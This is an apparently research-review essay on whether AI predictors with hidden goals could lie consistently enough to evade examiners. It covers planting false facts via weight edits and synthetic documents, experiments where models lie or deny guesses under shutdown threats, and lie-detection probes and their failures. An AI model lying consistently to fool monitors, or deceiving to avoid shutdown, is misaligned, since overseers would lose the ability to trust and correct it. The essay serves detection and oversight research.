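Two kinds of reporter would get all those cases right. The direct translator reports what the predictor knows. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the camera. Their answers differ if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, because the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. It answers from a false world model in which everything is as it appears to the examiner, so its answers agree with everything the examiner believes and need only be as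 coherent as a person's beliefs.

A penalty on complexity might favor the translator, because imitating a person's reasoning seems complicated. But the predictor may come to represent the world in terms very different from ours. Translating its knowledge could then become arbitrarily complicated, while imitating a person would be no harder than before.

A penalty on computation seems more promising, but it could also fail when the predictor has unfamiliar concepts. The translator can use conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the human simulator has to reason its way to a person's conclusions. But if finding the diamond in the predictor's model of the vault takes a long search, a rough imitation of a person could be faster.

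Carlsmith considers a speed argument about schemers. A schemer has to work out that good behavior in training serves its plan, while a system whose goal is just to do the task can skip this step. If computation is scarce, the extra reasoning might lower the schemer's performance, in which case training would select against schemers. But the amount of extra reasoning could be small, because a schemer needn't go through the whole plan every time it acts.

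The extra computation a predictor needs to lie depends on whether the lie is fixed. The overflow lie is fixed and takes no longer to calculate than the honest answer, so a penalty on computation has no effect on it. But if the operators lowered their threshold from 5% to 3%, the predictor would still say 5%, and they would evacuate the campsite.

An adaptable distorter has to work out which answer will get the result it wants. If it considers ten possible answers and forecasts what the operators would do after each, it makes ten forecasts on top of the honest estimate, which takes 11 times the computation. The Scientist AI Predictor would already be able to make these forecasts, because Bengio and colleagues require it to learn to predict the effects of its own answers. In a network with a fixed amount of computation per question, the extra forecasts would leave less for accuracy. If the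 distorter made them for every question, its loss would rise noticeably. It could limit that rise by planning only for questions that bear on its goal, but it would first have to recognize them, including questions about a footpath that never mention the dam.

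## Do false facts planted in language models spread to the facts they imply?

Staying consistent would be much easier for a distorter if changing one fact in its network automatically changed every answer that depends on it. Researchers have tested something close to this by planting false facts in language models and then asking the models about the consequences. Because the researchers altered these models from outside, the models had no goal that the false fact served and no reason to avoid contradictions. The experiments therefore show how far a false fact spreads by itself. A distorter that training had favored for its consistency might contradict itself less often than these models did.

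### Changing one stored fact

Knowledge editing means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact and keeps the rest of its knowledge. Developers want to use it to correct errors and update outdated facts, but experimenters often test it with false statements, such as "Apple developed the Chrome browser."

Many editing methods treat a layer of the network as a memory. When the network reads the word "Chrome", the layer receives a list of numbers k that identifies the browser. It multiplies k by a matrix of weights W to get another list, v, which carries information such as who developed Chrome. The editor calculates a list v* that would lead the network to answer "Apple", and adds a correction Δ to the weights so that

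(W + Δ)k = v*.

ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023) are two well-known methods for changing a fact in a language model by editing its weights. Each edit seems local because it targets a single association, but other facts use the same weights.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to find out whether edits reach the facts they imply. In one of their examples, the edit falsely makes someone called Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince. The benchmark has six criteria:

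| Criterion | What should be true of the model after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | It names Prince as a sibling of Carminowe, since the relation works both ways |
| Compositionality I | It includes Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | It names Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince |
| Subject aliasing | It gives the same answer about "Prince Roger Nelson" |
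| Preservation | It still names Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | It still names the same person as Prince's mother |

The first four criteria test whether the edit spreads where it should, and the last two test whether it leaves other facts alone.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on models with up to 20 billion weights. Average accuracy was only 38% to 66%, even though they counted only successful edits and questions whose original answers the model had known. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject, but often failed to carry over to logical consequences. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more facts tied to them.

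The edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. On GPT-2, the three methods scored only 34% to 39% on relation specificity, which measures whether such facts are preserved. Cohen and colleagues examined samples of 200 failures and found that in at least 68% of each sample, the model had replaced its old answer with a new wrong answer or no answer. These edits were much less tidy than the local patch at the dam. An examiner might notice the damage before finding any contradiction with the edited fact.

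A simpler method left the weights unchanged and put "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. On average, it beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% with this method, depending on the set of facts. It did worst on logical generalization, at 31% to 69%, partly because it often declined to answer.

This is roughly what we would expect from the false-premise strategy. A model that reads the premise with every question can use its ordinary reasoning to work out what follows, whereas an edit to the weights changes one association but does not itself connect it to everything else in the network.

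### Supplying the missing consequences

These models are now several generations old, but newer editing methods have the same weakness. AlphaEdit improves on MEMIT by restricting the correction Δ so that it doesn't change the layer's output for a large sample of unrelated facts. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) tested AlphaEdit on RippleEdits with 100 edits about popular subjects. AlphaEdit scored 100% on other names for the subject but 21% on logical generalization. On the two kinds of two-step question, it scored 48% (Compositionality I) and 0% (Compositionality II).

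The way these methods store an edit may explain the difference between the last two scores. The network retrieves the new fact when it processes the subject's name. A question about the siblings of Prince contains that name, but a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't, so the layer may never receive the k that retrieves the new fact. If a distorter's lie took effect only when a question mentioned the dam, the distorter would have the same difficulty with questions that mentioned only the footpath below it.

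The test itself may partly explain the scores of exactly zero. All three methods that Park and colleagues compared scored zero on those questions, including MEMIT, which scored 21% with GPT-2 on popular subjects in the original study.

*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses an external program to extend an edit to the facts it implies. The program searches Wikidata, a public database of facts, for patterns such as "a person's mother is the spouse of the person's father", then uses the language model to select the patterns that generally hold. If an edit gives Alice a new father, the program finds the rule about mothers, prompts the model for the name of the new father's wife, and edits Alice's mother to match. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%.

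Without the rules, the model usually failed to draw the implied conclusion even when it had both the planted fact and the linking fact. Dong and colleagues repeated the test using only questions whose linking facts the model already knew. An improved version of MEMIT scored 19.5% without the rules and 71.0% with them. Even when the question itself stated the linking fact, the score without the rules was only 33.1%.

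Rules don't always determine which conclusion to draw. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but either person's father could be changed to match. Dong and colleagues write both possibilities into their rules and let the user choose. The dam's distorter could similarly choose between the gate lie and the overflow lie, but would have to keep to that choice in every answer. Dong and colleagues also warn that the list of edits may grow exponentially as they add rules.

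A more recent method is designed to account for the facts that should change together with nearby facts that should stay the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues first tested five existing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods updated 63% of the facts that should have changed, but they also corrupted 65% of those that should have stayed the same. Corruption was more common where the facts to be preserved were densely packed in the network's internal representation.

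Their own method chooses the new values v for the edited fact and its consequences together. It penalizes very different values for facts with similar k, because a single matrix can't easily send nearly identical inputs to very different outputs. It also penalizes large changes to facts whose k resembles that of a fact to be preserved. It cancels the edit if the planned values would fail to produce the intended answers. On LLaMA3, the method scored 72.1% on logical generalization, compared with at most 63.1% for the other methods, and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with at most 58.7%.

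AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalization in the same comparison, nearly three times its score in the test by Park and colleagues. The two tests differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the higher score is that Huang and colleagues gave every method the implied facts as extra edits. If so, the improvement comes largely from working out the consequences beforehand, which a distorter that relied on patches would have to do itself. Even with the implied facts supplied, the best method still got more than a quarter of the logical consequences wrong.

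### Spreading by similarity instead of logic

A network learns by adjusting its weights, and an adjustment for one answer affects others whether or not logic connects them. The gradient of an answer's probability is a list showing how much the probability would change if each weight increased slightly. Suppose we raise the probability of answer x by moving the weights a small distance along its gradient. With η setting the size of the step, the probability of another answer y changes by approximately

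η × (length of x's gradient) × (length of y's gradient) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If both lengths are 1 and η is 0.05, a cosine of 0.8 raises y's probability by four percentage points, and a cosine of 0 leaves it unchanged. Nothing in the formula depends on whether x implies y.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this cosine in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* They edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, which take more complicated steps than the one above. The similarity of the gradients before an edit still correlated with how well the edit spread, with a coefficient as high as 0.85. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the spread.

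Their examples show what can go wrong when the similarity between statements doesn't match their logical relation. After an edit that made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". A statement and its negation use nearly the same words and had very similar gradients, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" for both. In another failure, a model gave "Syria" as DiCaprio's language instead of inferring that he speaks Arabic.

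Translation caused the opposite problem. The gradients for the same fact in English and Chinese had almost no similarity in the bilingual model Baichuan, and an edit in one language seldom reached the other. (The paper's abstract associates all these failures with low similarity, but for negation the similarity was high.)

An examiner could easily catch the negation error in a predictor, because its probabilities for an overflow and for no overflow would soon add up to more than 100%. Bengio and colleagues expect a predictor to have a shared representation of each fact, which would make such errors less likely. The models in these tests either had no such representation or had one that the edits did not change. But the edits targeted only one or a few wordings, so the models had little pressure to keep their answers to other wordings consistent.

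### Training on documents from a false world

Another way to plant a false fact, called synthetic document finetuning, is to train a model on many documents that take the fact for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompts that asserted the false fact. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with several paragraphs describing a world where the fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. In one such world, people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model used the description to write textbooks, news articles, research papers and other documents. For each fact, the researchers trained the model being studied on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

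The description is necessary because a false fact alone doesn't determine what else would be true. If gravity followed an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, the year on Earth might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. The description specifies such consequences so that the documents don't contradict one another.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the false fact affected related answers in three ways:

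- Practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- Questions about consequences that never mention the fact, such as which heat-related safety rules a commercial bakery should have.
- Rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

Another language model judged whether each answer better fitted the false world or the true one. The false facts affected all three kinds of answer when the researchers used synthetic documents or prompts, but AlphaEdit mostly failed. Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of the description.

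This is good evidence that a false fact can spread through a model's answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers are consistent with each other, because the judge compared each one only with two descriptions. A model could estimate the maintenance budget at double the normal figure in one reply and triple in another, and the judge would count both as fitting the false world. Measuring contradictions would require asking the model linked questions and combining its answers, as Potash did with unaltered models.

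Other tests checked whether the model would keep the false facts when challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They asked it to find the error in a text that stated the false fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns, pointing out the contradictions it caused. A prompted model often abandoned the fact, but a model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back with details from the false world.

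The researchers also examined the networks' internal activity with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. Facts planted by documents usually looked much like genuine knowledge, while facts planted by a prompt looked different.

How well a fact took hold depended on how much it contradicted:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
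|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, but the unaltered model often found such claims plausible already |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually took hold and survived challenges |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually took hold and survived challenges |
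| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Affected some answers but often failed under scrutiny |

The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, its critique correctly called the law false. The probes could also distinguish the obvious falsehoods from genuine knowledge. An inverse cube law conflicts with much more of what the network had already learned than a golfer's decision does, because planets couldn't keep stable orbits under it.

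That is a problem for a guardrail, because the lies it most needs to catch are more like the one about the golfer. For example, "Tonight's software patch is safe" contradicts no basic knowledge about the world. The experiment therefore makes it hard to argue that a network's weights can't hold a consistent but false picture of the world, at least for a modest lie.

The experiment by Slocum and colleagues provides much less evidence that ordinary training would plant a consistent false world in a network. They needed a language model to work out the consequences of the false facts and 40,000 documents to teach them. Their training rewarded the network for predicting text from the false world, while the Scientist AI's loss rises when an answer departs from the honest one. A hidden goal would have to produce a similar effect without these documents and despite the higher loss.

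### One model for many false premises

A distorter might need different premises for different occasions, and training a separate model for each false fact takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They wrote about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects and generated a few hundred documents for each. During training, the model saw a fact and then learned to predict a document that assumed the fact was true. They then gave the trained model false facts it had never seen.

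This is close to the strategy of silently adding a premise to the context of every question. The researchers counted a response as a success only if it acted on the false fact and didn't mention, even in the model's written reasoning, that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model (Qwen3-8B), 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When the original model acted on the fact, it almost always disclosed its source. A distorter would have to answer from its premise without disclosing it, and the trained model largely learned to do that for premises outside its training.

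On questions about consequences and numerical estimates, the model scored close to models trained on a single fact, except when the facts concerned events after its original training data. It did worse on practical tasks, where it mentioned the prompt more often. The researchers then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming the source. This improved the scores, but the researchers warn that the scores are harder to trust because the model was trained directly on the behavior they were measuring.

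In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then claimed that authoritative sources contradicted it. The model gave up the false fact more often than models trained on that fact alone. Reinforcement learning narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it.

However, a model that gives up a planted fact when a user says authoritative sources disagree can still be coherent. An honest predictor and a coherent distorter should both revise their estimates when they learn of such disagreement. To learn anything from a retraction, the examiner needs to know how easily the same model abandons a true fact when the user makes the same claim.

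Sutradhar and Roger also found no sign inside the network that it represented the planted facts as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a network's intermediate activity into the words it points towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, but in the trained model they were no more common for false facts than for true ones. The measure would miss doubt represented in another form, but the result suggests that an examiner can't rely on finding false facts labeled as false inside a network.

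The same training also works for many lies, because once the model has learned to answer from whatever premise it receives, each new lie takes only one new sentence in the prompt. In a distorter without such a prompt, the network would have to choose the premise itself, which these experiments did not test.

### How far can a fact travel in one pass?

When the Scientist AI Predictor gives a fast answer, a false fact must affect that answer within a single pass, without written intermediate steps. The questions in RippleEdits are at most two steps from the edited fact. The models that Slocum and colleagues tested could write out their reasoning, so their success with numerical estimates doesn't show that they could have reached the same answers without writing it out.

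Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2025 that a language model can take at least one intermediate reasoning step internally. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represented Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". A false intermediate fact can therefore change the final answer without appearing in the text.

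Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts without written reasoning. The models failed when they had learned both facts separately during this training, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and they already knew the other. A distorter whose lie rests on one false premise has the easier task, because the remaining steps are true and familiar. If the lie rests on two false premises learned separately, the distorter might fail to combine them.

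Models are less accurate when a question requires them to chain more facts together. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without writing out any steps, the best model answered about 60% of such two-step questions correctly and about a third of three-step questions. All the models were near chance on four-step questions. Models released since then may do better.

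In the dam example, the gate affects the overflow, the overflow affects the footpath, and the footpath affects the takings of a café at its end. If the network works out each answer from the gate, a false belief about the gate might change its estimate for the path but not its estimate for the café. The café estimate could then stay close to its honest value and contradict the others. The examiner could check for this by asking about remote consequences, first for an immediate answer and then with the steps written out. An honest predictor would also fail to follow some long chains, so the examiner would again need to know how often that happens.

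Training on synthetic documents can avoid this limit. If some of the documents mention the café's takings, the network can learn the false figure directly instead of deriving it from the lie about the gate. The network then needs fewer steps to answer, but someone must have worked out the figure before training began.

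## Do liars contradict themselves when questioned?

A model that has learned a planted false fact may treat it as true and so have nothing to hide. A liar still has the right answer available and must keep it out of every reply that bears on the lie. Researchers have told language models to lie, or given them a reason to, and then asked follow-up questions, but usually only one or two.

### One question after the lie

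In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told five models to mislead the user and to keep their later answers consistent with their false claims. The test had 600 questions on trivia, translation and mathematics. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the same model answered the question correctly without the instruction to mislead. After each lie, the researchers had the model write about something unrelated and then asked it a follow-up question.

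For trivia, the follow-up was a paraphrase of the first question. For translation and mathematics, another language model wrote a question that built on the false answer. Suppose a model had said that 47 + 38 is 95 instead of 85. The follow-up might be "What number added to 38 gives your total?" Answering 57 would be consistent with the lie, while the true answer, 47, would contradict it.

The table groups the results by whether the instruction to lie was in the system prompt, which developers write, or in the user's first message. The last column combines the two before it.

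| Model and place of the instruction | First lies | Lied again | Second lie agreed with the first | First lies kept up consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 309 | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 244 | 81% | 87% | 71% |
| o1, system prompt | 383 | 91% | 75% | 69% |
| o1-preview, user's message | 178 | 47% | 60% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, system prompt | 463 | 7% | 47% | 3% |
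| Gemini 1.5 Pro, user's message | 544 | 7% | 59% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, system prompt | 543 | 8% | 52% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, user's message | 547 | 8% | 50% | 4% |

The 88% figure for GPT-4o covers only the cases where it lied twice. If we also count the times it stopped lying, it kept up about two-thirds of its lies. Gemini and Llama nearly always dropped the lie at the second question, so their agreement rates of 47% to 59% are based on only 34 to 46 second lies each.

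Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models struggled because they had to recall the instruction to deceive and work out what their earlier false answer implied at the same time. Gemini and Llama seem to have had trouble mainly with recalling the instruction. A predictor with its own goal wouldn't depend on an earlier instruction, so how often these models stopped lying is weak evidence about how such a predictor would behave. How well their second lie fitted the first is more relevant.

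These models could reread their first lie because it was still in the conversation, yet GPT-4o contradicted it about one time in eight. A stateless distorter would have no earlier answer to reread, but it could reconstruct its lies if it derived them from one false premise, like the suspects in Jehiel's model who can work out their old lie from what they know about themselves. The models could not have reconstructed their lies without the conversation, because arithmetic gives no reason to choose 95 over 94 as a lie.

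The experiment asked only one follow-up question. If GPT-4o had an 88% chance of staying consistent on each further question, and the questions were independent, it would stay consistent through ten of them only about a quarter of the time. Real follow-up questions wouldn't be independent, since a model that had settled on a clear false story might answer all of them consistently. The experiment also didn't measure how often the same models would contradict themselves on the same follow-ups while trying to tell the truth.

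All five models date from 2024. Potash found that the best current models contradict themselves very little on linked probabilities, so they would probably also lie more consistently than these five. But Potash tested honest answers, and a model that keeps those consistent may not be as good at keeping false answers consistent.

### The same conversation, several times over

A liar who can see the whole conversation can adjust its answers to fit. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) prevented this with a guessing game. The model secretly picks an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answers yes-or-no questions about it. With four fruits, the game allows three direct guesses, so a cheating model could say no to all three and claim that it had picked the fourth.

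The researchers made one copy of the conversation, as it stood just before the first guess, for each object still possible, and asked about a different object in each copy. An honest player says yes in exactly one copy. If the model says no in all of them, its answers contradict each other, because it must have picked one of the objects.

When the prompt gave only the rules, none of the three models tested denied every object. When the prompt said that the model would lose if it had to say yes, the rate was at most 1.3%. But when the prompt added that a losing model would be shut down, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, and GPT-4o in none.

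The lists and questions were the same throughout, as in the comparison of dams with and without a campsite, so ordinary incoherence can't explain the increase. But the test doesn't show whether the two models denied a fixed choice or switched to a different fruit whenever someone guessed the right one.

The game also gives a liar an unusually strong reason to contradict itself. A coherent liar that had picked the apple could pretend to have picked the pear, but it would then have to say yes in the copy that asked about the pear. Its answers would contain one yes, like an honest player's, so it would gain nothing unless it could predict which guess came first. It could do better in every copy only by contradicting itself. The distorter at the dam, by contrast, could keep the campsite open with any of several coherent lies. The rates of 42% and 27% therefore don't measure how often a goal leads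 to contradictions when a consistent lie would serve it just as well.

Asking about the same thing both directly and indirectly can also expose a liar. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion weights to believe that the user was a woman or a man, and to deny having any such belief. When the user asked one of these models about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. But when the user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the form for a woman.

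The researchers tested the models on tasks unlike any in their training, in which the user's gender was relevant but nobody asked about it. The models trained from Qwen 3.5 relied on the hidden belief in 60% of cases and those from Qwen 3.6 in 78%. These figures include cases where the belief appeared only in the model's written reasoning, so an examiner who saw just the answers would catch fewer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes an earlier dataset with the same kind of secret. That dataset counts a denial as a lie because parallel tests show that the model knows the user's gender.

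This is the clearest example of an examiner catching a lie with a question that never mentions it, like the question about the footpath below the dam. However, training had taught the models both to use the belief and to deny it, and they had no reason to translate the sentence as if they didn't hold the belief. A predictor whose goal depended on keeping the belief secret would have that reason, and we can't tell from this experiment how well it would hide the belief.

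An examiner may sometimes be able to expose a lie just by rephrasing the question. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral choices where honesty had a disadvantage. Rephrasing the question, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the network's internal activity changed deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. The models also became more honest when they reasoned first, whereas people given time to deliberate tend to become less honest. Yuan and colleagues think honesty is the more stable default in these models. That stability presumably comes from training that rewards honest answers, so it might not hold for a distorter whose training favored lying. Honest answers can also change with the wording, as Potash found in all seven of his models, so an examiner would have to allow for that.

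### Finding a lie without a contradiction

Many lie-detection methods use follow-up questions but don't check whether the answers are consistent. In one method, the model answers 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, and how strongly it leans towards yes or no is tested for a pattern. In another, the model is asked "did you lie in the last message?" Its reply is ignored, and a probe trained on lies and honest answers is applied to the network's internal activity while it answers. The probe may detect the lie even if the model always answers "no" and so never contradicts itself.

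Cooney and colleagues tested both methods, along with a probe that reads the activity during the original answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
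| Probe on the original answer | 85% | 52% |

The drop matters for a predictor with a hidden goal because such a predictor would have learned its lies in training. The researchers also put the secret about the user's gender into an ordinary prompt, to separate the effect of training from that of the subject matter. The "did you lie?" probe then scored 85%, which suggests that training had made the lies harder for the probe to detect. The other two methods did badly even when the secret was in the prompt. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 82%, but the researchers had kept only cases where that reasoning revealed the belief.

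Better probes may overcome much of this. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that contradicted something the model knew. In one test, two models denied having a certain hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, the two models' transcripts had the same form, but the strongest probe still caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

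Comparing those answers with one another could not have achieved this, because there was nothing in them to compare. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes also work well in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective. If that holds for goals that nobody planted, an examiner might catch even a predictor whose false answers are perfectly consistent. But the examiner would need access to the network, and the network would have to contain some trace of the truth for the probe to find.

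Answering everything from a false world model is the most coherent way for a distorter to lie. It may also be the hardest to detect from inside the network, if the network uses that model for all its reasoning and not just for its answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to separate true statements from false ones, especially when both came from the same character. Facts planted by training can also look genuine inside a network.

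To test how much access an examiner needs, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four language models and varied what the examiner could see. For familiar kinds of lies, detection improved most when the examiner could see one hidden layer of the network as well as its text and word probabilities. More layers, more examples and larger probes helped only modestly. For unfamiliar kinds of lies, larger probes kept helping, but more access didn't always. An examiner who can't see hidden layers or word probabilities has only the predictor's answers to work with.

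### How much extra work is a lie?

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the number of tokens (pieces of words) in that reasoning is a simple measure of effort. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three models 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. The system prompt told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care whether its answers are true. The bullshitter was a control, since it can answer falsely without working out the truth.

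| Reasoning tokens, relative to a truthful answer | Liar | Bullshitter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 times | 2.1 times |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

Gemma also gave 28% of its truthful answers without any reasoning, but only 6% of its lies, and the table leaves those cases out. So lying took more tokens in all three models. But the bullshitter used about as many tokens as the liar, or more, so it is doubtful that the liar's extra tokens came mainly from finding the truth and then avoiding it.

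The written reasoning suggests several other causes. The models spent tokens working out what their role required and checking that their choice fitted it. Qwen's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the instruction was a test of its safety training. A predictor with a goal of its own would have no role to interpret and might have no tendency towards honesty, so this extra reasoning would disappear. The liar also had to choose among three wrong answers. A distorter has to choose among possible lies too, but it could settle that choice once in training.

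The control is also flawed because Morales and colleagues told every model to think carefully, which is hard to combine with not caring about the truth. As a bullshitter, GPT-OSS still picked the right answer 76% of the time, so its answers were not independent of the truth.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) studied models playing games in which nobody told them to lie. In the standard version, a model chose A or B, sent the other player a message about its choice, and then waited for the other player to choose. All 18 models misrepresented their choice at least some of the time. Eleven of them did so significantly more often than in a version where the other player had already chosen and the message could have no effect.

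Four of the models reasoned in writing, and their reasoning was longer when they went on to mislead the other player. This comparison avoids the problem of the assigned role, but it doesn't show whether lying causes longer reasoning or the reverse. Lying may take more reasoning, or a model that reasons for longer may be more likely to notice that lying would help it. Taylor and Bergen made the comparison after seeing the results and call for further work on what the reasoning contributes.

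*Rift* (2026) uses a measure called residual rank to look for effort inside the network. In two models, it was higher for every lie the model had invented than for the matching truth, and it rose again when the model was prompted to hide the lie. *Rift* acknowledges that the longer prompt might explain the second increase. But a typical language model performs about the same number of operations on each token whether it is lying or not, so the different internal activity isn't extra computation, though it may help an examiner detect the lie. Any overhead has to appear as more tokens, or as worse answers from the same number of tokens.

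These experiments all measure the extra effort a single lie takes. Morales and colleagues cleared the model's memory after every question, so its lies didn't have to be consistent with each other. Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether lies were consistent, but didn't report how much effort consistency took. No one seems to have directly measured the extra tokens, time or errors when a model sustains one lie through a long series of linked questions. To do so, researchers would have to ask the same model the same series of questions twice, once with a reason to lie and once without, and compare both the effort and the contradictions.

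### What is known about people

The idea that lying takes effort comes from psychology. In *Lying Takes Time* (2017), Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants and found that people answer more slowly when they lie. The average difference was about one standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen lie would take longer than a randomly chosen truth about 77% of the time. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites an earlier analysis of 41 studies where the difference was only 0.18 standard deviations, so the lie would take longer about 55% of the time.

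Much of the disagreement probably comes from the method. The studies in the 2017 analysis used computers to time people as they answered many questions, each of which they had to answer immediately. Even then, lies took only slightly longer than truths. In an experiment from *When deception becomes easy*, truths took 1.41 seconds on average and lies 1.58, and the gap depended partly on how often people had to lie. Suchotzki and colleagues also found from 17 further studies that people can learn to defeat such tests.

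Most of these liars were told to lie. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) asked people to name the color of a square or lie about it. Lying slowed people more when they had two or three possible lies to choose from instead of one, but the delay was shorter when they chose to lie than when the experimenters told them to. If language models are similar, experiments that order them to lie overstate how hard lying is for a predictor with its own goal.

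Some interviewers try to make lying harder by adding mental work, such as asking for the story in reverse order. In 2017 Aldert Vrij, Ronald Fisher and Hartmut Blank combined studies of this and related techniques, and reported that the techniques raised the accuracy of lie detection from 56% to 71%. Erik Mac Giolla and Timothy Luke disputed this in 2021, finding a much smaller benefit when ordinary observers made the judgments. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues) examined response times in 21 studies with 792 people and found no evidence that extra mental work widened the gap between lies and truths. The equivalent for a predictor would be to cut its computing time. That might hinder a distorter that computes its lies afresh, but it would also make an honest predictor less accurate, and it would not expose a lie stored in the weights.

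Contradictions are a poor sign of lying in people. Annelies Vredeveldt, Peter van Koppen and Pär Anders Granhag reviewed the research in 2014 and found that liars are often as consistent as truth-tellers from one interview to the next, and sometimes more so. Liars tend to repeat a prepared story, while truth-tellers reconstruct what happened from memory each time, adding some details and losing others. An examiner who treated every small discrepancy as a lie would therefore accuse many honest people.

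Liars do worse on questions they haven't prepared for. Two people who falsely claim to have had lunch together will usually have agreed on what they ate, but perhaps not on where the other diners sat. Training could prepare a predictor for far more questions than two people can rehearse, because it can cover millions of them, and a predictor doesn't get nervous or forget. The human studies provide little evidence about how much computation that would take. Their results do suggest asking about consequences that the liar had no reason to work out in advance, and withholding the evidence until after the answer. A suspect who doesn't know about the camera in the shop may deny having been there, and a distorter may make the same mistake if it has no information about which facts the examiner can check.
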